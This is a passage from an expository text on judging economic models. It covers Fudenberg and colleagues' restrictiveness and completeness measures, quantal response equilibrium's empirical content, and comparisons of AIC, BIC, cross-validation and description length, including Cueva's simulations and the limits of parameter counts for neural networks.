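### Completeness and restrictiveness

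Fudenberg and colleagues pair restrictiveness with completeness, which measures how well a model predicts real data. Accuracy alone is hard to interpret. As Fudenberg and colleagues put it in the 2019 paper, being right 55% of the time would be a striking success for predicting whether a stock will rise and a terrible result for predicting the motion of the Earth. Completeness therefore compares a model's improvement over a baseline with the largest improvement possible:

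$$\kappa = \frac{e(f_{\text{base}}) - \min_{\theta} e(f_\theta)}{e(f_{\text{base}}) - e(f^*)}.$$

Here $e$ is the average error in predicting new observations, $f_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline, $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $f^*$ is the best possible prediction from the same information. For certainty equivalents, the researchers estimate $f^*$ with the lookup table of average answers. A completeness of 0 means the model predicts no better than the baseline, and 1 means it predicts as well as possible.

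A fully complete model predicts as well as possible from the information it uses. If that information is only a gamble's prizes and probabilities, the model can be fully complete and still miss every difference between people. Its errors would then shrink only if researchers added information, such as a person's age or earlier choices.

Restrictiveness uses no real answers at all. Its formula is

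$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[d(\mathcal{F}_\Theta, f)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[d(f_{\text{base}}, f)\right]},$$

where $f$ is a randomly generated data set and $d(\mathcal{F}_\Theta, f)$ is the error that remains after fitting the model to it as closely as its parameters allow. For gambles with two prizes, researchers calculate it as follows:

1. Choose the eligible data, meaning the answers that count as possible. Fudenberg and colleagues required each certainty equivalent to lie between the gamble's two prizes. They also required it to rise whenever a prize or the chance of the larger prize rises, a condition known as first-order stochastic dominance.
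2. Draw a data set at random, with every eligible data set equally likely. The computer picks one number for each gamble and discards the whole set if it violates the dominance condition.
3. Fit the model to these numbers as if they were real answers, and record the average squared error. Do the same for the baseline, which values every gamble at its average payoff.
4. Repeat this many times (they did it 1,000 times) and divide the model's average error by the baseline's.

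A model with a restrictiveness of 0 can fit any eligible data. At 1, it fits random data no better than the baseline does.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied both measures to the answers that 179 people gave for 25 gambles with two possible gains. They used a version of cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with three parameters: $\alpha$ for the curvature of utility and two for the weighting function,

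$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}.$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets the curvature of the weighting function. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$, a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.09, a probability of 0.99 gets about 0.91, and a probability of 0.5 gets 0.5. The parameter $\delta$ sets the elevation, raising or lowering the whole curve. With $\delta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 1$, a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of about 0.44.

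They compared this with disappointment aversion, a theory that Faruk Gul proposed in 1991, in which people give extra weight to outcomes worse than the gamble's certainty equivalent. It has the same utility function and a weighting function with one parameter, $\eta$:

$$\tilde{w}(p) = \frac{p}{1 + (1-p)\,\eta}.$$

| Model | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
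| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

CPT's high completeness is less impressive given its low restrictiveness. A restrictiveness of 0.28 means that CPT removes 72% of the baseline's error on random data. It removes 95% of the removable error on real data, so it fits people's behavior better than it fits random data, but it would have had much of that success on random data too. Disappointment aversion removes 53% of the baseline's error on random data but only 27% of the removable error on real data, so its flexibility mostly helps it fit patterns that people don't show.

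### What each parameter adds

On gambles with two possible gains, disappointment aversion is a special case of CPT. If $\eta = 1/\delta - 1$, its weighting function is identical to CPT's with $\gamma$ fixed at 1. Comparing the two models therefore isolates the effect of $\gamma$, which controls the curvature of the weighting function. Adding $\gamma$ to a model that already has $\alpha$ and $\delta$ raises completeness from about 0.27 to 0.95.

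*Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) lists the restrictiveness of every smaller version of CPT on the 25 gambles. It also gives new estimates that cover all possible gambles with two gains. These estimates use random smooth functions that assign a value to every gamble, instead of random lists of 25 numbers.

| Parameters free to vary | Restrictiveness on the 25 gambles | Restrictiveness over all two-gain gambles |
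|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ (expected utility) | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| $\gamma$ | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| $\delta$ | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| $\alpha, \gamma$ | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| $\alpha, \delta$ | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| $\gamma, \delta$ | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| $\alpha, \gamma, \delta$ (full CPT) | 0.28 | 0.56 |

Adding the elevation parameter $\delta$ to a model with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ cuts restrictiveness on the 25 gambles from 0.51 to 0.28, and Fudenberg and colleagues report that adding it to any version of CPT increases completeness only slightly. The model with $\gamma$ alone has one parameter fewer than the model with $\alpha$ and $\delta$, yet it is both more complete and more restrictive. Expected utility is nearly as complete as disappointment aversion and much more restrictive.

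On the 25 gambles, curvature ($\gamma$) and elevation ($\delta$) reduce restrictiveness by about the same amount. Adding $\gamma$ to a model with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ reduces it by 0.21, and adding $\delta$ to a model with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ reduces it by 0.23. Starting from expected utility, the reductions are 0.40 and 0.42. Curvature is worth including on these gambles because it improves the fit to real people. Fudenberg and colleagues also say that curvature reduces restrictiveness only modestly and elevation reduces it a lot. The estimates for all two-gain gambles support this claim better, since there $\gamma$ reduces restrictiveness by 0.11 and $\delta$ by 0.21 when each is the last parameter added.

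These results apply only to gambles with two outcomes. CPT's restrictiveness was 0.57 on 18 gambles with three possible gains and 0.83 on 10 gambles with six. This is probably because a gamble with two gains needs only one decision weight, since the two weights sum to one, whereas a gamble with six needs five, and in CPT all five come from the same curve. Gambles with many outcomes are therefore a harder test of CPT. On 25 two-outcome gambles over losses, restrictiveness was 0.31, so switching from gains to losses makes little difference when the number of outcomes stays at two.

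### Why games look so different

Fudenberg and colleagues also studied what people do the first time they play a game. Their data covered 466 games in which each player has three actions, and the models predicted how often people would choose each one. In the logit level-1 model, players assume that their opponent will choose at random, and they respond using the logit choice rule. In the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, some players choose at random, some give the best response to random play, and others respond to a mixture of the less sophisticated players. One parameter sets the proportion of each type. A third model adds the logit rule to this hierarchy.

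| Model | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.992 | 0.436 |
| Logit level-1 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.727 |
| Logit cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 0.971 | 0.729 |

All three models predict real players' choices much better than they predict random data, on which they remove at most 3% of the baseline's error. Data were eligible as long as players chose an action that is always worse than another at most a third of the time, and an action that is always best at least a third of the time. Making this condition stricter never brought any model's restrictiveness below 0.89. The extra levels of reasoning in the logit hierarchy add almost nothing to the simpler logit model.

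Theories of games appear to rule out far more than CPT does, partly because of the baselines used. In the games, the baseline predicts that people choose each action a third of the time. Random data have the same average, so the baseline is already the best single guess and a model has little room to improve on it.

For gambles, the baseline is the average payoff, which is often a poor prediction of random answers. Suppose a gamble offers a 95% chance of the larger prize, and the computer draws its certainty equivalent evenly from the range between the two prizes. The average answer is the midpoint of that range, but the baseline predicts a value near the larger prize. CPT can predict the midpoint for every gamble by setting $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, which gives each prize a weight of one half whatever its probability. For this gamble, predicting the midpoint removes about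 71% of the baseline's expected squared error. CPT can therefore get a low restrictiveness score partly by ignoring probabilities, without matching the details of each random data set.

The dominance condition makes the random answers depend to some extent on probabilities, so this calculation doesn't apply exactly to the published figure. The choice of baseline also doesn't affect which of two models is more restrictive on the same data. But the scores of 0.28 for gambles and 0.97 for games can't be compared directly.

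### When random errors can explain anything

Logit models of games assume a specific kind of random error, but if the modeller can choose the errors freely, a model may rule out no behaviour at all. The best-known case is quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player adds a random error to the average payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest total. In equilibrium, these payoffs reflect how the other players behave, including their errors.

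Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response equilibrium can match any distribution of behaviour in any single game. This holds even if the modeller requires the errors to be independent across actions or to have the same distribution for every action, but not both.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give an example in which one person chooses between two options that pay 1 and 2. Suppose the person chooses the worse option nine times out of ten. A modeller can fit this by setting the error on the better option to zero and making the error on the worse option 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so that it averages zero. Nine times out of ten, the worse option then appears to be worth 3, and the person takes it. The same method fits any other frequency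 $p$ between 0 and 1, using an error of 2 with probability $p$ and $-2p/(1-p)$ otherwise.

These errors are independent but have different distributions. Even if both errors must have the same distribution, the model can still predict that the worse option is usually chosen, as long as the errors can be correlated. Suppose the worse option pays 1 less, and the better option's error is drawn evenly from between −10 and 10. The worse option's error is that number plus 2, minus 20 if the sum is above 10. Both errors are then spread evenly between −10 and 10. But the worse option's error is 2 higher whenever the better option's error is below 8, so the worse option is chosen 90% of the time.

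In a game, the equilibrium condition doesn't rule out any behaviour, because the other players' observed behaviour determines the average payoff of each action a player can take. The modeller can then construct each player's errors separately, just as in the example with one person. Having people play the same game thousands of times wouldn't help, since the errors can match any resulting frequencies.

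Haile and colleagues conclude that the fit of quantal response equilibrium to a single game is informative only if the assumptions about errors rule out some choice probabilities, but they don't conclude that the model is wrong. Assuming logit errors is often restrictive enough. For a player with three actions, two choice probabilities could otherwise vary freely, and the logit version usually confines them to a set of curves. But in a symmetric game where each player has two actions, it may rule out little.

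Researchers have also relaxed the model when its restrictions failed. When a single logit parameter for both players didn't fit a set of two-action games, McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber proposed giving each player a different one. In another experiment, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected a version with independent, identically distributed errors, then fitted the data by adding a parameter for risk aversion.

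Regular quantal response equilibrium is Goeree and colleagues' reply to the general problem. Instead of starting with the errors, they put four conditions on the relation between payoffs and choices:

- **Interiority:** every action has some chance of being the player's choice.
- **Continuity:** small changes in payoffs don't cause jumps in choice probabilities.
- **Responsiveness:** raising an action's payoff makes the player more likely to choose it.
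- **Monotonicity:** players choose actions with higher average payoffs more often.

Monotonicity rules out a person who chooses a payoff of 1 over a payoff of 2 nine times out of ten. Independent, identically distributed errors guarantee monotonicity, but so do many other error distributions, such as normal errors with any correlation when there are two options. In a single choice between two options, the conditions still allow the worse option to be chosen with any frequency below one half. They rule out more in games because they link the players' behaviour. If the column player's choices give the top row a higher average payoff than the bottom row, the row player must choose the top row more often.

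Another solution is to keep the errors fixed and change the payoffs. Someone with the independent errors in the example would still take 1 over 2.9 nine times out of ten, but would never take 1 over 3.1. A second experiment could easily refute this prediction. Haile and colleagues recommend tests like this, which assume that the errors stay the same, or vary only in limited ways, across related games.

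### How much depends on the researcher

Restrictiveness avoids some of the difficulties with exact fit, but the researcher has to decide which data are eligible. Fudenberg and colleagues accept that no single choice is correct. They imposed the dominance condition because CPT was already known to imply it, and they wanted to measure what else the model rules out.

When they dropped the condition, CPT's restrictiveness rose only from 0.28 to 0.29, which they present as a sign that the measure is robust. But CPT's average squared error on the random data rose by about 60%, from 63.75 to 102.41, and the ratio stayed nearly the same only because the baseline's error rose almost as much. The increase in CPT's error supports another of their claims, that dominance makes up a large part of CPT's empirical content, but this increase doesn't show up in the restrictiveness score.

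They also give every eligible data set the same probability, partly because this leaves the researcher nothing more to choose once the eligible set is fixed, which makes it harder to pick a distribution that favours a particular model. A uniform distribution is also easy to simulate and resembles Selten's use of area. They prove that this way of averaging follows from a few general conditions, including one that treats all eligible data sets alike. Without that condition, researchers could weight the data sets by how plausible they find them.

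But "the same probability" depends on the scale. Certainty equivalents spread evenly in dollars are not spread evenly in logarithms of dollars, and the gambles don't determine which scale is right. Fudenberg and colleagues tried 100 distributions close to the uniform one and got scores between 0.27 and 0.32, so small departures don't matter much, but this test gives little evidence about large ones.

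The new estimates for all two-gain gambles are a tougher check. Full CPT's restrictiveness doubled, from 0.28 to 0.56, and the score for $\gamma$ alone rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Fudenberg and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger space of possible valuations. But the size of that space isn't the only difference between the two sets of scores, because the new random functions are also smooth and come from a different distribution, a Gaussian process restricted to functions that respect dominance. Full CPT remained the least restrictive model and expected utility the most restrictive, and these rankings are much more reliable than the exact numbers.

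The 2026 extension also covers models in which prices or other causes depend partly on the behaviour that the model is supposed to explain. In one application, researchers predicted the market shares of 24 breakfast cereals in 94 markets. When they treated prices as given, a standard logit model had a restrictiveness of 0.154, and a more flexible "mixed" logit, which lets tastes vary between shoppers, had a restrictiveness of 0.112. But sellers may set prices in response to demand that researchers can't observe, so the researchers also tried separating out the effect of price with other variables that they assumed were unrelated to this hidden demand. Restrictiveness rose to 0.758 for the standard logit and 0.679 for the mixed logit. Most of what these models rule out therefore comes from the added assumption, much as the content of quantal response equilibrium comes from assumptions about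 errors.

For games with several equilibria, the extension measures the model's fit using whichever equilibrium is closest to each random data set. A theory that allows every level of cooperation, as Fehr and Schmidt's can in the common-pot game with punishment, would therefore score close to zero.

Yes-or-no data create a further difficulty. Ellis and Neff showed in 2025 that if researchers measure error by counting disagreements between a model and random yes-or-no answers, a very broad class of models has a restrictiveness of 1 when there are infinitely many possible questions. This is because no model with limited flexibility can predict an endless series of coin tosses better than guessing would. Fudenberg and colleagues reply that the problem is the measure of error, which researchers should choose to suit the application. They prefer to measure errors in predicted amounts or choice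 probabilities. This is reasonable, but it gives researchers one more thing to choose.

### Is a more restrictive model better?

Fudenberg and colleagues treat restrictiveness as desirable in itself. If two models predict equally well, they prefer the one that rules out more. They also have a practical reason, since a flexible model may fit quirks of one data set that don't carry over to another, as some evidence on transfer suggests. But restrictiveness is not useful without accuracy. A model that always predicts the average payoff is as restrictive as possible, yet its completeness is zero.

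In their study of microfinance in 43 Indian villages, a detailed model of how news of the loans spreads through a village had a restrictiveness of 0.93 but a completeness of only 0.07. A linear regression based only on how well connected the village leaders were did better on both measures, with 0.98 and 0.26. There is no reason to prefer a model that does worse on both, even if it sounds more realistic.

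When one model is more complete and the other more restrictive, the two measures don't determine which is better. CPT, for example, predicts people's behavior far more accurately than disappointment aversion but is less restrictive, so it isn't better on both measures. Fudenberg and colleagues leave the decision to the researcher, since the right balance depends on the purpose. Selten's score fixes the weighting by subtracting area from hit rate point for point, while Harless and Camerer's menu shows which theory is best under each weighting. Description length, a measure from information theory, sets a weighting by adding a model's misfit to a penalty for the range of data it could have fitted.

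## Choosing between models when parameter counts mislead

Description length is one of several scores that combine a model's fit and its flexibility in a single number. The two that researchers use most often, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), measure flexibility by counting parameters:

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln \hat{L} + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\ln \hat{L} + k\ln n.$$

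Here $\hat{L}$ is the probability of the observed data at the best-fitting parameter values, $k$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of observations. The researcher picks the model with the lowest score.

### What AIC, BIC and cross-validation estimate

AIC estimates how badly a fitted model will predict a new sample of the same size. Because of overfitting, $-2\ln L$ is usually lower in the sample used to fit the parameters than in a new one. In large samples the difference averages about 2 per parameter, so AIC corrects for it by adding $2k$, where $k$ is the number of parameters.

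Bayesian statisticians compare models by how probable each one makes the data, averaged over all its parameter values rather than calculated at the best-fitting ones. BIC approximates this average. Its penalty is larger than AIC's when there are eight or more observations, and with 50 observations it is 3.9 per parameter.

For the person who picked A seven times out of ten, a model that assumes no preference has an AIC of 13.9, and a model that fits the chance of picking A has an AIC of 14.2. The BIC scores are 13.9 and 14.5. The model that assumes no preference has the lower, and therefore better, score on both criteria.

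Cross-validation guards against overfitting without counting parameters. In the five-fold version, the researcher divides the data into five parts, fits the model to four of them, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been predicted once. The score is the average accuracy on the parts left out.

These methods serve different purposes. If one of the candidate models is true, BIC will almost certainly select the smallest true one once the sample is large enough. AIC has no such guarantee, but it predicts better in large samples when every candidate is only an approximation. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) attributes the long debate between users of AIC and BIC to disagreement about which situation is more common. No method can fully combine both advantages. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) cites Yuhong Yang's proof that, in regression,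 a method that always selects the true model in the long run can't also have the best worst-case rate of prediction error.

AIC and BIC give the same penalty to any two models with the same number of parameters, even if one is more flexible. Heck, Moshagen and Erdfelder (2014), in *Model selection by minimum description length*, give an example from the study of perception. Two classic laws relate the strength of a stimulus to the strength of the sensation, one with a power function and one with a logarithm. They have the same number of parameters, but the power law can fit a wider range of data.

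### Description length

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, recommends the model that allows the shortest description of the data. In information theory, the ideal code for data $x$ with probability $P(x)$ has length $-\ln P(x)$, so more probable data get shorter descriptions.

A model with free parameters contains many probability distributions, and it isn't a code until the researcher combines them into one. Simply using the best-fitting distribution for whatever data turn up would be cheating, because the best-fit probabilities of all possible data sets add up to more than 1. The normalised maximum likelihood code divides by their sum:

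$$P_{\text{NML}}(x) = \frac{P_{\hat\theta(x)}(x)}{\sum_y P_{\hat\theta(y)}(y)},$$

where $\hat\theta(x)$ stands for the parameter values that fit $x$ best. Taking minus the logarithm gives the description length:

$$\text{description length} = -\ln P_{\hat\theta(x)}(x) + \ln \sum_y P_{\hat\theta(y)}(y).$$

The second term is the model's complexity. To calculate it, the researcher fits the model separately to every data set $y$ that the experiment could have produced, adds up the resulting probabilities and takes the logarithm. A model with no free parameters has a complexity of 0. A model that could fit any of 100 data sets perfectly, and no others at all, has a complexity of $\ln 100$, or 4.6.

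Ten choices between A and B can form 1,024 different sequences. If the chance of picking A is a free parameter, the probabilities of these sequences, each computed at its own best fit, add up to 4.66. The complexity is the natural log of that sum, 1.54. The fitted model's description length for the seven-to-three split is then 6.11 + 1.54 = 7.65, compared with 6.93 for the no-preference model, so the no-preference model again wins. If the modeller assumes that the person never prefers B, the chance of picking A must be at least one half. The model still has one parameter and the same AIC and BIC penalties, but its complexity drops to 1.04 because it can no longer closely fit sequences with mostly Bs.

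*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) explains why choosing models by description length prevents overfitting. The probabilities a code assigns to all possible data sets must sum to 1, so a model that fits some data sets well must fit others worse. Among all such codes, normalised maximum likelihood has the smallest worst-case gap between its description length and that of the best-fitting distribution in hindsight.

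Most experiments have too many possible data sets to add up, so researchers use an approximation that Rissanen published in 1996:

$$\text{complexity} \approx \frac{k}{2}\ln\frac{n}{2\pi} + \ln\int \sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\;d\theta.$$

The matrix $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much the probabilities of the data change when the parameters change slightly. The integral is large if moving the parameters through their whole range changes the predictions a lot relative to the noise. For the ten choices, the integral equals $\pi$, and the approximation gives 1.38 instead of 1.54. The part that grows with the sample, $\frac{k}{2}\ln n$, is half of BIC's penalty. BIC therefore leaves out the integral, which distinguishes between models with the same number of parameters and matters most in small samples.

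### Two theories with two parameters each

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, compared these methods on simulated data, where he knew which model was true. One model was expected utility with $u(x) = (\omega + x)^{\alpha}$, where $\omega$ is the person's existing wealth. The other was dual theory, which Menahem Yaari proposed in 1987. It keeps utility linear and transforms only the probabilities, here with a two-parameter version of Prelec's curve:

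$$w(p) = \exp\!\left(-\delta(-\ln p)^{\gamma}\right).$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets the curvature and $\delta$ the elevation.

Each simulated person gave certainty equivalents for 50 gambles with two prizes between 0 and 1. Cueva added random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the difference between the prizes. He generated 10,000 data sets from each model, fitted both models to each, and counted how often each method picked the true model.

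| True model | Complexity | AIC | BIC | Cross-validation | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.88 | 48% | 48% | 68% | 99% |
| Dual theory | 5.12 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |

Expected utility is less flexible than dual theory because $\alpha$ and $\omega$ change the concavity of utility in much the same way. An even chance of 1 or 0 has a certainty equivalent of 0.457 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\omega = 1$, and 0.456 with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\omega = 0.7$. In dual theory, curvature and elevation change the weights in different ways, so the model can fit many more patterns, including accidental ones. When expected utility was the true model, dual theory still fitted better about half the time, and whenever it did, it also had the better AIC and BIC.

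Dual theory's complexity is 3.24 higher than expected utility's, so it has the shorter description length only if its best fit makes the data at least about 26 times as probable as expected utility's best fit does. It met that threshold in about 1% of the data sets generated by expected utility and in 99% of those generated by dual theory.

Cross-validation did badly for another reason. Expected utility's parameters are weakly identified in this experiment, so the data barely determine them. In the example above, risk aversion lowers the certainty equivalent only 0.043 below the average payoff of 0.5, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. When Cueva fitted the model to 40 of the 50 gambles, the estimates therefore depended heavily on the noise in those answers. He attributes the result to the unstable predictions this produced for the other ten. Dual theory's predictions were steadier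 and often more accurate, even though it was the wrong model.

Cueva used five folds throughout, but a different way of splitting the data might have worked better. *Consistency of cross validation for comparing regression procedures* (2007) proves that, under certain conditions, cross-validation will almost certainly pick the better of two procedures in large samples if the researcher chooses suitable proportions for fitting and testing.

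The result held across a grid of 100 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\omega$. Description length recovered expected utility at least 96% of the time for every combination, whereas AIC and BIC did so less than half the time for 55 of them. The noise level mattered more. With very little noise, every method was almost always right. With noise at 18% of the difference between the prizes, description length recovered dual theory only 89% of the time, because noisier data make the models harder to tell apart and the description-length penalty then favours the simpler one.

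### How the choice of gambles changes flexibility

A model's complexity also depends on the questions in the experiment. Cueva showed this with two one-parameter models, one with only utility curvature $\alpha$ (and no existing wealth) and one with only weighting curvature $\gamma$. He kept the number of gambles at 50 but changed the payoffs or the probabilities.

| Gambles | True model | Complexity | Description length | AIC and BIC | Cross-validation |
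|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of both | $\alpha$ | 2.50 | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| | $\gamma$ | 2.18 | over 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Payoffs from 0.3 to 0.7 | $\alpha$ | 0.19 | 99% | 88% | 56% |
| | $\gamma$ | 2.18 | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Probabilities from 0.32 to 0.42 | $\alpha$ | 1.97 | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| | $\gamma$ | 0.04 | over 99% | 88% | 49% |

Utility curvature has little effect on the model's predictions when the payoffs span a narrow range. At $\alpha = 0.5$, an even chance of 1 or 0 has a certainty equivalent of 0.25, half its average payoff. For an even chance of 0.7 or 0.3, the certainty equivalent is 0.479, close to the average of 0.5. With narrow payoffs, the model therefore predicts answers close to the average payoff whatever the value of $\alpha$, and its complexity of 0.19 is about what a model with a single prediction would have.

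A narrow range of probabilities has the same effect on weighting, because Prelec's curve with $\delta = 1$ hardly changes probabilities near its crossing point of 0.37. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.22, while a probability of 0.42 gets 0.39.

In both narrow experiments, AIC, BIC and cross-validation made more mistakes when the less flexible model was true. An experimenter who used only narrow payoffs and compared the models by cross-validation would often conclude that people weight probabilities even if they didn't. Cueva points out that researchers can calculate complexity before they collect any data, so they could check a planned set of gambles for this bias and change the gambles if they find it.

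### Reanalysing 179 people's answers

Cueva then analyzed real answers, the certainty equivalents that Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper had collected from 179 Zurich students. Fudenberg and colleagues also used these data. Cueva chose a model for each student separately, using all 50 gambles, half of them over losses. The largest model was a version of cumulative prospect theory with separate utility curvature for gains ($\alpha$) and losses ($\beta$) and two weighting parameters ($\gamma$ and $\delta$). It had no loss aversion parameter because no gamble mixed gains with losses.

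| Model | Complexity | Description length | BIC | AIC | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 2.83 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Expected utility | 5.93 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Weighting, $\gamma$ only | 5.63 | 86 | 49 | 29 | 26 |
| Weighting, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ | 9.85 | 56 | 70 | 53 | 43 |
| Full model, $\alpha, \beta, \gamma, \delta$ | 17.13 | 15 | 44 | 76 | 78 |
| Five other models | 5.93 to 13.48 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 21 |

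By every method, most people weight probabilities, with at least 158 of the 179 students assigned to a model that includes $\gamma$. But description length most often selected the model with curvature alone, while AIC and cross-validation most often selected the full model.

The size of the penalties explains most of this. The full model has three more parameters than the model with $\gamma$ alone. To justify them, the log-likelihood has to improve by 3 under AIC, 5.9 under BIC and 11.5 under description length. AIC and BIC also penalize each added parameter equally, whereas the increase in complexity depends on which parameter is added. Adding elevation to a model with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ raises complexity by 4.4, while adding a separate curvature for losses raises it by 3.2.

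With real data, nobody knows which model is true, so these counts can't show which method was right. Description length could be removing terms that only fit noise, or it could be removing real features of people's preferences that 50 noisy answers are too few to establish.

### Fairness and patience

Cueva's other two applications use fewer parameters. In an experiment by Topi Miettinen and colleagues, 96 people played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Each person said in advance what they would do as first mover and how they would respond, as second mover, to cooperation and to defection, which gives eight possible plans. Cueva assumed that everyone had accurate beliefs about how often second movers cooperate, and worked out which plans each theory allows.

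He compared each theory's description length with that of a code that treats all eight plans as equally likely. The compression gain is positive when the theory's description is shorter. The exact version of a theory treats all plans it doesn't allow as equally bad, and the other version uses the logit choice rule.

| Theory | Parameters | Plans allowed | Complexity with logit | Gain, exact version | Gain with logit |
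|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | −16.7% | −5.5% |
| Altruism | 1 | 3 | 1.37 | −40.1% | −24.4% |
| Homo moralis | 1 | 3 | 1.35 | −6.7% | 10.7% |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 3 | 1.34 | −11.9% | −4.0% |
| Conditional welfare | 2 | 4 | 1.59 | −16.1% | 0.2% |

(The parameter counts exclude the logit sensitivity.) Inequity aversion has two parameters but is slightly less complex than either one-parameter theory. Homo moralis, in which people partly consider what would happen if the other player acted as they do, is the best theory on every measure. It allows three of the eight plans, and 55.2% of people chose one of them, so it scores a respectable 0.177 on Selten's measure. But its exact version gives a longer description of the data than treating every plan as equally likely, because the choices of the other 45% take so much information to describe. Only the logit version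 makes up for this added length.

These figures assume that each person has their own parameter values, so the complexity penalty applies once per person. A model with the same parameters for all 96 people would have a much smaller penalty per person but would fit less well.

The application to patience compares two formulas for how much a reward loses value when it is $t$ periods away. Hyperbolic discounting, $(1 + \gamma t)^{-\alpha/\gamma}$, allows only decreasing impatience, in which an extra delay matters less the further off it is. Constant sensitivity, $e^{-(at)^b}$, allows decreasing impatience when $b$ is below 1 and increasing impatience when $b$ is above 1. Both have two parameters, but in Cueva's simulations the complexity of hyperbolic discounting was 4.54 and that of constant sensitivity was 5.95. When hyperbolic discounting was true, AIC and BIC selected it 62% of the time,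 cross-validation 58% and description length over 99%. When constant sensitivity with increasing impatience was true, AIC and BIC selected it over 99% of the time, and cross-validation and description length each did so 90% of the time.

Cueva also applied both formulas to 402 answers that Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues had collected from 67 people. Constant sensitivity had a slightly higher log-likelihood than hyperbolic discounting, 54.15 against 53.85, and did better on AIC, BIC and cross-validation. But its complexity was also higher, at 8.25 against 7.31, so hyperbolic discounting had the shorter description length. The difference was only 0.64, which corresponds to odds of less than two to one. The reanalysis is better evidence that these answers can't distinguish the two formulas than that people discount hyperbolically.

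### What the penalty depends on

Cueva's paper is a preprint from August 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Its penalties also depend on choices that could reasonably have been different.

The complexity penalty depends on the range allowed for each parameter. In the first simulation, Cueva drew dual theory's $\gamma$ from between 0.2 and 0.8 and its $\delta$ from between 0.5 and 1.5, but he calculated its complexity for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and every positive $\delta$. Using the narrower ranges in his formula lowers the complexity from 5.12 to about 3.8. Doing the same for expected utility gives a negative number. The exact penalty can't be negative, because it is the logarithm of a sum of best-fit probabilities that is always at least 1. The Fisher approximation is therefore unreliable when the data barely determine the parameters, even though the penalties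 it produced worked well in the simulations.

Grünwald and Roos regard the problem of ranges as general. Many common models have infinite complexity unless the researcher restricts their parameters, and it's often unclear where the limits should go. Instead of hard limits, they prefer a "luckiness function", which gives some parameter values more weight than others. This makes the complexity finite, but the researcher still has to choose the function.

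The noise also needs a lower limit. If it can be arbitrarily small, the model can distinguish between arbitrarily similar answers and its complexity is infinite. For the Zurich data, Cueva set the minimum standard deviation at 1.4% of the difference between the prizes, because the experiment recorded certainty equivalents only to the nearest twentieth of that difference. The limit affects only comparisons between models with different numbers of parameters. Doubling it would cut the extra penalty on the full model from 11.5 to about 9.4, which could change the selected model to a larger one for some students near the borderline.

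Heck and colleagues also warn that in small samples, the Fisher approximation can penalize a nested model more than the larger model that contains it. The larger model is then always selected, because its fit is never worse. In one of their examples, this happens with fewer than 292 observations even under the best experimental design. It can't happen between models with the same number of parameters, so it doesn't affect Cueva's main simulations. The models in the Zurich reanalysis have different numbers of parameters, but their complexity rises with each added parameter, so the penalties are at least in the right order.

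A more basic limitation is that Cueva's simulations test whether a method can find the true model, and one of the two candidates is always true. Someone who only wants to predict choices may not care which model is true. For prediction, cross-validation is right to pick a false model if a stable estimate of it predicts better than an unstable estimate of the true one. Description length can also be worse for prediction. Grünwald and Roos report that when one candidate is nested in another, predictions from standard description-length methods can improve more slowly than the best possible rate, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

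Researchers who want to know whether people really have a separate elevation parameter have more reason to use description length. They should still check that the answer stays the same under reasonable changes to the parameter ranges and the noise limit.

### Parameter counts in neural networks

Parameter counts are even less informative for large neural networks. Suppose a network with a million adjustable weights learns to sort 50,000 pictures into ten categories. Guessing at random has no parameters and scores about 230,000 under both AIC and BIC. The network's penalty alone is 2 million under AIC and 10.8 million under BIC, so both criteria would favour random guessing even if the network classified every new picture correctly.

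Many of the weights in a neural network don't add flexibility of their own. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged, and if a unit's output has a weight of zero, its input weights have no effect. The usual derivation of BIC fails for such models. Grünwald and Roos describe a replacement by Sumio Watanabe that uses an effective number of parameters, which can be much smaller than the actual number. Description length doesn't require a parameter count, but it has no single value for these networks. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020), which studies models with more parameters than observations, notes that the complexity varies with the luckiness function the user chooses.

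## Whether two fitted terms can be estimated apart

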